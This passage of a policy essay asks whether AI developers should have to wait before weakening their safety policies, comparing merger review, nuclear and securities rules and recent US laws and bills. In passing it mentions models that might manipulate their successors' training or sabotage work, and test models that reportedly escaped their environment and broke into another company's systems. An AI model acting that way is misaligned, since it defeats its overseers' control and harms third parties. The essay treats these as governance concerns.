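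The study also explains why some workers don't serve out their notice. Suppose two more months on the job are worth $6,000 to a worker but cost the employer $10,000. If the employer pays the worker $8,000 to leave now, both are $2,000 better off. If the extra months are worth $12,000 to the worker, the worker would want more to leave than the employer would save, so the worker stays. The right to notice therefore gives workers something to bargain with even though they can't prevent the layoff.

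### Four uses of a waiting period

People used these waiting periods in different ways, and each use depends on something different.

| Use | What someone does during the wait | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stops the act, or gets a court to stop it | All six parts of a usable power to block |
| Referring | Gives evidence to a body that can block | That body's willingness to act |
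| Bargaining | Offers consent, or an end to the trouble, in return for changes | Something the other side wants or fears |
| Self-protection | Gets out of the way of the harm | A way out that people can take without anyone's permission |

Referring a deal helps only if someone else has the power to block it. The Massachusetts commission can improve the evidence and make inaction embarrassing, but its two referrals of Partners ended differently because Healey was prepared to sue in only one case.

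Bargaining depends only partly on the power to block. Reagan dropped the Stinger missiles when Congress was close to overriding him, much as merging companies sell factories when they expect a lawsuit. Risch had no legal power to stop the F-16 sale, but he got his conditions because the administration wanted to keep a working relationship with his committee. Laid-off workers can bargain over their right to notice even though the layoff will go ahead. But this kind of bargaining gets people only what the other side will concede to avoid trouble or delay. The committees lost most of the leverage their holds gave them when the Trump administration stopped caring about their goodwill.

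Layoff notice is the clearest exception to the claim that waiting periods work mainly when someone has a power to block. It is also a large exception, since every OECD country requires such notice. The claim's second premise, that somebody must be able to stop or alter the outcome, is wrong in this case because workers benefit from the notice even though the layoff goes ahead as planned.

But people can protect themselves only under particular conditions. The workers know they will be affected and can look for a new job on their own, and a job offer solves much of the problem. People who live near the target of a future airstrike get no notice of an arms sale, and 30 days' notice wouldn't help them much. Patients can't easily avoid higher insurance premiums after a hospital merger, because those premiums go up even for people who never use the hospital.

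A delay can help people at risk a lot, even when nobody can stop the act, if they can protect themselves. Otherwise, it helps mainly if somebody with a power to block acts for them, or if somebody else has enough leverage to win changes. Three cases are too few to show how often people can protect themselves, but those exposed to a hospital merger or an arms sale mostly can't.

### Whether time to reflect is enough

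Delay might also be useful because it gives the people in charge time to think. Giroti (2025), in *Made in the U.S.A*, argues that congressional input adds value to an arms sale "regardless of its ultimate effect", because it gives the public a voice in an important decision and because shutting the public out damages trust in government. That is a reasonable argument for notice and debate, but it concerns democratic legitimacy more than whether the sale goes ahead. Giroti doesn't think debate is enough either, and proposes requiring Congress's approval for the riskiest sales, which now go ahead if Congress does nothing.

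There is little evidence that any of these decision-makers changed course before facing much pressure, as some should have if reflection alone changed many decisions. The president sends Congress formal notice only after deciding that he is ready to proceed. Partners had a year to think about the commission's final report on South Shore but kept pursuing the purchase for most of that year. It gave up only after losing its settlement and facing a lawsuit.

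Some reflection presumably goes unrecorded, as when an official drops a bad idea before announcing it to avoid a public debate. Reflection also works better when the person reconsidering would be hurt by a mistake. American consumers who buy something from a door-to-door salesperson generally have three business days to cancel, and a buyer who regrets an expensive vacuum cleaner has a strong reason to do so. A hospital system whose merger raises other people's insurance premiums could reconsider for much longer and still find no reason to stop.

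## What would have to wait when an AI safety policy is weakened

The HSR Act delays one event, the closing of a merger. A law that delayed the weakening of AI safety policies would also have to specify which event it delays. It could delay the change in wording or the developer's first action that the old wording would have ruled out. The wording might change months or years before the developer uses the change.

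### How a policy change differs from a merger

A merger closes on a single day, when the companies come under one owner, so the agencies know exactly what to delay. A new safety policy also has an effective date, but often nothing else changes on that date. Over the next year or more, the developer may train a stronger model, let its own staff use it, sell access to it, and perhaps publish it for anyone to download.

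Outsiders can also recognize a merger fairly easily. A weakened policy is harder to spot because a reader has to compare two versions of a technical document and know which differences matter. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revised a footnote about protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Its security standard had covered theft by all insiders except those who were both highly sophisticated and working for a foreign state. The revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that handle the weights.

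Anthropic called this a minor revision and put the security standard into effect the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the more likely danger. That may be right, but the company had still removed a protection it had promised, and few people outside AI security would have noticed.

Merger law also provides a legal standard, the Clayton Act's test of harm to competition. No American law forbids a developer to weaken its safety policy, so a judge would have no standard to apply. Legislators could write one, but it would be hard to use. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It can't show that the risk is high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial.

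### What a developer can and cannot take back

Restoring a policy's old wording would not undo everything a developer had done under the new one, and some actions are harder to reverse than others.

| What the developer does | How it could reverse this | What it could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Loosens the policy's wording | Restore the old wording | Lost trust, and any rival's policy that changed in response |
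| Trains a more dangerous model | Delete the model | Copies that thieves had already taken |
| Sells access to the model | Block some answers or withdraw the model | What users had already learned or done |
| Publishes the model's weights | It could not | Every copy that other people had downloaded |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) planned for several of these reversals. If a model needed stronger safeguards than it had, the company could block responses or switch customers to a less capable model. In an extreme case, it would delete the weights. But the policy warned that a model might be unable to pass the safeguard tests if the company released its weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards with further training.

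A model that never leaves the company can also do lasting damage. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy describes how a model that staff use widely could manipulate the training of its successors, and shutting down the first model would not repair the later ones.

Of these acts, publishing weights is the most like closing a merger. It happens on a particular day and everyone can see it. It is even harder to undo, because no court could collect every copy of a published model, whereas JELD-WEN did eventually sell its factory, twelve years late.

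### When current and proposed laws require disclosure

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unlike the HSR Act's 30-day wait, which comes before a merger, this period starts after the change. A developer that loosened its policy on March 2 could release a model before publishing its justification on April 1.

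SB 53 also requires the developer to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. This is the only disclosure due by the time the model is released, and the developer can publish the report and the model together.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. But a developer may avoid a violation by loosening its framework first. SB 53 leaves unclear which version binds a developer that has adopted new rules but not yet published them. If the published version binds, a developer that wants to act under the new rules quickly has a reason to publish them sooner, though it still wouldn't have to wait after publishing.

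The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July 2026, would define the term as a significant change to the framework, including a change in how the developer assesses, reduces or manages catastrophic risk. A Commerce Department official would write more detailed criteria. But the bill would let developers publish their justification up to 30 days after the change.

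Like SB 53, the bill would require a report before or at the same time as deployment. Under the bill, releasing an existing model's weights would count as a modification that can require a new report. But neither SB 53 nor the bill creates a waiting period for policy changes or releases.

The bill contains something close to a legal standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Outside assessors would use this test to judge the precautions, but a developer would not have to pass it to change its policy.

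### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic wrote the first of these safety policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the company still described it as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Under the policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons needed a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If Anthropic did not yet have the required security for one model, it promised not to train another that was equally or more capable ("We will pause training") until that security was in place.

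On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its most dangerous models are safe. Anthropic wrote that it would promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

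| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if a model needs security that is not yet in place | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched |
| Competitors | In a footnote, may lower safeguards if a competitor reaches a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones | Competitors' conduct helps decide when the stronger commitments apply |
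| Automated AI research | Security and a written safety case required once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Planned measures begin once a model can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Reports on risk | Summaries when the company deploys a model | A full report every three to six months |
| Changes to the policy | Published before they take effect | Published on or before the day they take effect |

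The approval process stayed much the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect, so outsiders had a few hours' notice at most. People inside the company had much longer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, but its version history (2026) includes none for version 3.0, so readers had to compare the two versions themselves.

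SB 53 had passed by then, but it is unclear how it applied to this revision. Anthropic says it meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy may still fit SB 53's broad definition of a framework. If it doesn't, a waiting period that covered only the legally required document would not apply to promises a company made elsewhere.

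Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. It had hoped that governments would act as models improved, but governments moved slowly. It also thought that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

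The company also argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

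In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of "abandoning many previous commitments", including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use its decision as an excuse. They also thought a real pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Admitting a high risk in a report while defending the release would attract much less attention.

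But Williams and Freund came to view the change more favorably after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also thought the old policy gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

### Why people dispute whether a change is a weakening

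Karnofsky argues that the old policy never bound Anthropic as tightly as many readers believed, though he accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the footnote about competitors let it lower its safeguards in some circumstances. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that earlier descriptions of such policies included a promise to delay AI development "if needed", and thought it would be strange to read this as applying only if competitors delayed too.

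The footnote weakens the critics' case but does not refute it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to have the safeguards unless it could point to a competitor that was creating a serious risk without them. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund explain, the company starts from a lower level of protection and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its competitors do more. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether those conditions apply. In those cases, the new policy does not require the stronger safeguards that the old one did, so the change weakened the policy.

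It may still have been a good decision. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. A developer can also loosen a rule to do the work better. In 2024 Anthropic extended the time between its main safety tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing.

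A safety law could make a developer wait whenever it removed or loosened a commitment, and leave the reviewer to decide whether the change was wise. Merger law works in a similar way, since the duty to file depends mainly on a deal's size, not on whether the deal is harmful. If the wait depended instead on a revision's overall effect, a developer could drop a firm promise, add several vague goals, and argue that the new policy was stronger overall.

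### How nuclear plants and stock exchanges change their own rules

Some American companies already have to send changes in their own rules to a regulator. Nuclear plants, for example, have quality-assurance programs, which include the inspections, audits and records that show whether safety equipment works as designed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a description of each plant's program. Under 10 CFR 50.54(a), the requirements for a later change depend on whether it reduces the plant's commitments.

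Under the rule quoted by the NRC (1999), a plant can change its program without prior approval if the change "does not reduce the commitments" that the agency accepted earlier. If the change does reduce them, the plant must submit it and explain why the program would still meet the federal quality standards. According to the NRC's text of the rule, the change is considered accepted when the agency sends a letter saying so or 60 days after submission, whichever comes first. The plant can therefore go ahead if the agency doesn't respond in time, as merging companies can when an HSR waiting period runs out.

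In practice, the plant's operator makes the first decision about what counts as a reduction, because it sends a change for approval only if it thinks approval is necessary. In 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned to let plants make a wider range of changes without approval, arguing that this would make the rules more efficient. The NRC responded in 1999 by listing six types of change that it considered administrative and routine. A list like this settles the easy cases in advance, but someone still has to judge whether other changes count as reductions.

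Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires stock exchanges to file rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether the new rule is stricter or looser, so exchanges have less room to argue about what counts as a reduction. The SEC publishes each proposal and takes public comments. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a change cannot take effect unless the SEC approves it or the law otherwise permits it.

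The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the change, reject it, or start proceedings to decide whether to reject it. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC can take up to 45 more days if it explains why or the exchange agrees. If the SEC does nothing by the deadline, the law treats the change as approved.

An exchange can choose to have some changes, including many fees, take effect as soon as it files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. In May 2021 the SEC (2021) suspended new charges by the New York Stock Exchange's group of exchanges, including monthly fees of $2,500 to $3,500 for connections to other companies' data feeds. Suspension works well for a fee because the exchange can stop charging it and refund customers, but it would do little about an AI model whose weights were already public.

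The SEC can also shorten a wait when it sees no reason for one. In April 2026 it waived a 30-day delay so that the Texas Stock Exchange and its parent company could reincorporate quickly, after the exchange argued that its governance would not materially change. The SEC kept its power to suspend the change during the first 60 days.

AI developers might need a similar waiver. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after February's, dated April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8. If every revision had to wait 30 days, Anthropic would have published two of these before the previous version took effect. Some of the changes also improved or clarified the policy. The April 29 version, for instance, let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and a wait would only have delayed that protection.

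The nuclear rule would deal with this by letting improvements take effect at once. But it compares each change with commitments that a regulator has accepted. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks but doesn't require the state to approve them, so a developer that expected to wait before loosening a promise might promise less from the start. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for every framework, which would limit how little a developer could promise.

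### Whether the wording or the first act should wait

A waiting period for changes to a policy's wording would be simple to run. The developer would publish the new policy and keep the old one in force for a set time. Employees, customers and officials could read the proposal and object before it took effect, which nobody outside Anthropic had a chance to do in February 2026.

But that wait might end long before anything dangerous happened. If Anthropic had been required to wait 30 days after publishing version 3.0, the new policy would have taken effect on March 26. Karnofsky wrote in February that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the more dangerous thresholds within two years. Reviewers would therefore have spent the 30 days arguing about models that probably did not exist yet.

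One threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, was closer to being reached. On February 10 Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not have this ability, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 dropped the threshold two weeks later. Keeping it for another month would probably have changed little, because Anthropic already had the required security and had just published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

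The waiting period could instead apply to the first act that the old policy would have prevented. Suppose a developer drops its rule against publishing the weights of models that could help novices make biological weapons on March 2, and plans to publish such a model on September 1. A 30-day wait on the policy change would end on April 1. A 30-day wait on the release would require the developer to give notice by August 2, when a reviewer could test the actual model.

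Waiting at that stage would hurt the developer more, since it would have a finished product and competitors with products of their own. The act may also be hard to identify. Outsiders can't see most training runs, and the developer may be the only one who knows which safeguards the old policy would have required. If the policy has been revised several times, it might be unclear which old version to compare with.

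In a staged release, a wait tied to deployment would not stop the developer's own staff from using the model, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party. For some dangers, allowing that use would be like letting a buyer run the target company before the merger closed, which the HSR Act forbids.

Requiring two notices would avoid some of these problems. The developer would publish any loosened commitment before it took effect, then give notice again before first doing something the old commitment ruled out, at least if it could not reverse that act. Publishing model weights would clearly count as irreversible. Internal use might also count if the model could interfere with its successors, but a reviewer would need access to the company's records to know when that use had begun.

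## Government bodies that could act before a weaker policy takes effect

No American law makes a frontier developer give notice before it weakens its safety policy. Suppose one did, and on March 2 a developer told the relevant officials that on April 1 it would drop its rule against publishing the weights of models that could help novices make biological weapons. The officials would have the notice they mostly lack today, but to stop the change by April 1 they would also need the other five parts of a usable power to block: a right to act, a legal standard, a remedy that comes in time, enough staff, and the will to use them.

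### State attorneys general

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety policies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. But based on the dates the consultancy KPMG (2026) lists, only California's law was in force at the start of December 2026.

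| State | Law | In force from | Developers must publish and follow a framework from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

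New York's penalties were originally ten times higher. The state cut them in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois figures come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that preceded the final act.

SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies its framework rules to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the example, the attorney general could seek a penalty if such a developer published the weights on March 20, while the old policy was still in force. If the developer waited until April 2, there would be no breach to sue over.

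The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. But the developer only has to describe its approach, even if that approach is lax. It could probably raise its thresholds without violating the law, though it probably could not delete them.

SB 53 does little to prevent even a clear breach of a developer's framework. A $1 million penalty applies only after the breach and is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the framework rules cover. The law provides for court orders to protect whistleblowers but not to make a developer follow its framework. It does leave existing remedies in place, including California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. A judge might stop a planned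 breach under that law because breaching a framework would be unlawful. Stopping a developer from weakening its framework would be much harder, because the attorney general would have to argue that a change SB 53 allows is still unfair.

The attorney general can also sue over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Justifying the new rule with safety tests the developer had never run would be a violation. But the suit would be about the explanation, so the developer could correct it and keep the rule.

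SB 53 may sometimes give the attorney general early warning. It protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or a violation of the law. This would probably cover an employee who reported that dangerous model weights were about to go online, but it might not cover one who knew only that the company planned to reword its policy.

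Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps its legally required framework separate from its main safety policy. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53 and European rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document "watered-down". The Preparedness Framework provides for stopping development when a model reaches a "critical" level of capability in biology, hacking or AI research. The coalition found no such commitment in the new document. If SB 53 covers only the new document, OpenAI could drop that commitment, even after promising to keep it, and the attorney general would have nothing to enforce.

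New York has also given a regulator a role. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" for the state's Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the department will house a new office to exercise it. By contrast, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says only the attorneys general enforce the three laws. The New York Law Journal describes lawsuits by New York's attorney general over missing reports and false statements.

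The rulemaking power may matter more than who brings the lawsuits. The new office might be able to require developers to give notice before they weaken their frameworks, without new legislation. A developer would probably argue that the RAISE Act lets the state regulate what companies disclose but not delay their decisions. Nobody will know how far the power goes until the office writes its rules and a court reviews them.

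Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers, under the engrossed text, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow their own frameworks. This should make breaches easier to find. But the auditor doesn't judge the framework itself, so a developer that loosened its policy in April could pass an audit in December.

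### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have another source of power over OpenAI, because a nonprofit controls it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. In October 2025, in exchange for conditions that OpenAI accepted, both agreed not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

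Some of these resemble a small private version of the HSR Act. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the corporation
- a change to the corporation's mission
- a loss of the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the corporation's directors, or another material cut in its special shareholder rights
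- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must contain all the material facts, and an incomplete one doesn't count, much as an incomplete merger filing is rejected. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at OpenAI's expense. But the agreement gives him no express veto, so if he objected, he would have to negotiate or go to court.

OpenAI must also tell California in advance about material changes to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board and can halt a model's release. The agreement doesn't specify how far in advance. Delaware gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Neither list includes changes to the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI were the developer in the example, it could drop its rule on April 1 without warning either office. California could still learn of the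 plan at one of the quarterly meetings that the corporation's senior staff have agreed to attend.

With 30 days' notice, the two attorneys general could apply a legal standard to the decision to weaken a policy, which SB 53 does not provide. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. An attorney general could therefore argue that the directors had approved the new rule to win customers, without showing that OpenAI had broken the old one. The agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the state could ask for an order before April 1.

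Winning would still be hard. OpenAI's directors could say that publishing the weights would help scientists develop vaccines, and a judge might be reluctant to second-guess them. Internal messages about revenue would be the best evidence against them, but 30 days is a short time to find those. Delaware took more than a year to review the restructuring, with help from outside lawyers and an investment bank. California can hire experts at OpenAI's expense for the four changes that require 21 days' notice, but it would probably have to pay for its own experts on a safety policy.

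Both offices have said they are willing to act. Not For Private Gain quotes California's Rob Bonta as promising to keep "a close eye on OpenAI" and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". OpenAI gave them reason to watch closely in July 2026, when it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The next month the company said it would update the Preparedness Framework with new safeguards. If an update weakened the policy instead, the agreements wouldn't entitle either attorney general to advance notice.

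The agreements bind only OpenAI. If another developer weakened its policy, neither attorney general could use them.

### White House review of new models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up something close to a 30-day merger review for AI models. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer could therefore release its model on the fifth day without violating the order.

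Even this mild version nearly failed. In May the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, after David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, phoned the president that morning with objections. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, note that the draft allowed 90 days for review. They also doubt that the Commerce Department's AI testing center had enough staff, since developers had recently released six models in three months. The final order shortened the review to 30 days, which makes the work harder for the same staff.

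Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the U.S. government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would start with a limited rollout, but that this was "not our preferred long term model" and he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

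OpenAI cooperated with a request, much as past administrations respected congressional holds on arms sales even though the holds had no legal force. It also had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that refuse to join the voluntary reviews could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts. A developer that cared less about those contracts, or more about beating a competitor, might have refused.

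The government has gone beyond requests at least once. Axios reports that Anthropic had already revoked access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a "rare Commerce Department directive". By August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was complaining that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The executive branch may therefore have more practical power over a release than any state does. But without a published standard, developers can't know in advance what would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat all developers the same way.

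None of this is a review of a safety policy. If the developer in the example had no finished model on March 2, the government would have nothing to test. If it had one, the classified tests would measure hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology might not be covered. Officials could also clear a model whose developer had just weakened its policy, because they would be assessing the model's abilities rather than the developer's earlier promises.

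### The FTC and deceptive promises

The FTC can also act against deceptive business practices, which Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids. It can seek a preliminary injunction under Section 13(b), the same provision it uses against mergers. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC would have a fairly simple case if the developer kept advertising its old rule after April 1, but if the developer announced the change honestly, it would be hard to say that anyone had been misled about the new policy.

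The FTC has challenged some openly announced changes. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, but then revised its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to the old information was unfair, and the company settled.

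This precedent would help most if customers had given a developer something, such as confidential data, in reliance on its safety policy. In the example, the people at risk may never have used the developer's products. The FTC could argue that publishing the weights is unfair to them because it is likely to cause substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The argument fits the statute's wording, but a judge would have to accept a new use of consumer law within a month, based on evidence that experts dispute.

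The FTC's current leaders might not want to try. In December 2025 the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the administration's AI policy. This suggests that the agency is wary of using consumer law against AI developers, though one reversal doesn't show that it would ignore a much more dangerous product.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

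The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials much stronger powers, but mostly over AI models. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill went to committee, and if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

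At least every six months, outside assessors licensed by the Commerce Department would examine the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The U.S. House text would give the assessors access to a developer's records, staff and systems, and would have them examine the risks from models that only its own employees use. Someone outside the company could then see what happens before a release.

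The assessors could recommend changes to a safety policy but could not order them. The bill sets deadlines for a developer to respond to a report and penalties for failing to respond, but it does not directly require the developer to follow the recommendations. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

The deadlines would also be too late in the example. The department could order a special assessment as soon as it received notice. If the assessor delivered a report ten days later, on March 12, the developer would have until March 26 to respond. The assessor would then have until April 2, the day after the new policy took effect, to say whether the response was adequate.

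If Commerce's minimum requirements for frameworks were strict enough to rule out the new policy, the U.S. attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to the federal system, could ask a court for an injunction. But the bill, like SB 53, mostly lists subjects that must be addressed, and it lets the department decide how strict the requirements are.

The strongest power in the bill is in Section 8, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve certain kinds of harm, such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's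 control.

Before making a full finding, the secretary could issue a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding. Anyone who violated an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

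The secretary could stop a model first and defend the decision afterward, as the European Commission can with mergers. American merger agencies have no power this strong. A court could generally review the secretary's order only once it became final.

But a change in a policy's wording would not be an imminent catastrophic risk. In the example, the secretary could act only if the developer was about to publish a dangerous model. Even then, the evidence might be as unclear as Anthropic's findings on biological risk. If the secretary waited for better evidence, the weights might already be public by the time it arrived.

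The bill would also remove some existing protections. The secretary's emergency orders would become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could stop the administration from blocking releases under unspecified criteria, but it would remove powers that officials might need if the section turned out to be too narrow. The bill would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as risk disclosure and audits. A court would have to decide how much of SB 53 and the other two state laws survived.

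### A federal floor that developers could not go below

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, deals more directly with weakened policies. Under its proposal, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every large developer's safety policy and raise them as safety research improved. The technical rules could become looser if better methods made that possible, but the public's margin of safety could never shrink. ARI presents this as a cure for a system in which developers "can revise their own safety commitments at will".

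If the minimum standards already banned publishing the weights of models that could help novices make biological weapons, the developer in the example could not lawfully drop its rule. Officials would not have to show that a disaster was imminent or that the company had misled anyone. Government examiners would check both whether a developer was following its policy and whether the policy met the standards. The regulator could eventually let licensed private examiners do some of the checks on whether developers were following their policies, but it would keep the job of deciding whether those policies met the standards.

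ARI's plan also has something like an automatic waiting period. If officials and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, further development or release would stop until they settled the dispute. In an emergency, senior officials could stop a model immediately. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, so a judge would become involved much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

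A floor would not stop a developer whose policy was stricter than the minimum from weakening it to the minimum. The plan might even discourage companies from doing more than the minimum, because the regulator could use one company's stronger measures as a reason to raise the standard for everyone. A company that voluntarily tried an expensive safeguard might never be allowed to stop using it.

"Margin of safety" would also be hard to measure. If a developer wanted to replace slow human checks with a faster automated system that caught different kinds of misuse, the regulator would have to decide whether the public was as safe as before, and the tests might not give a clear answer. The regulator would need a permanent expert staff, and ARI proposes dedicated funding and special hiring powers to get one. Merger agencies have been building this kind of expertise for decades.

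### The European Union's AI Office

Europe already has officials who can question whether a safety policy is good enough. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including help with biological weapons, regardless of their own policies. The duty began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until August 2, 2026.

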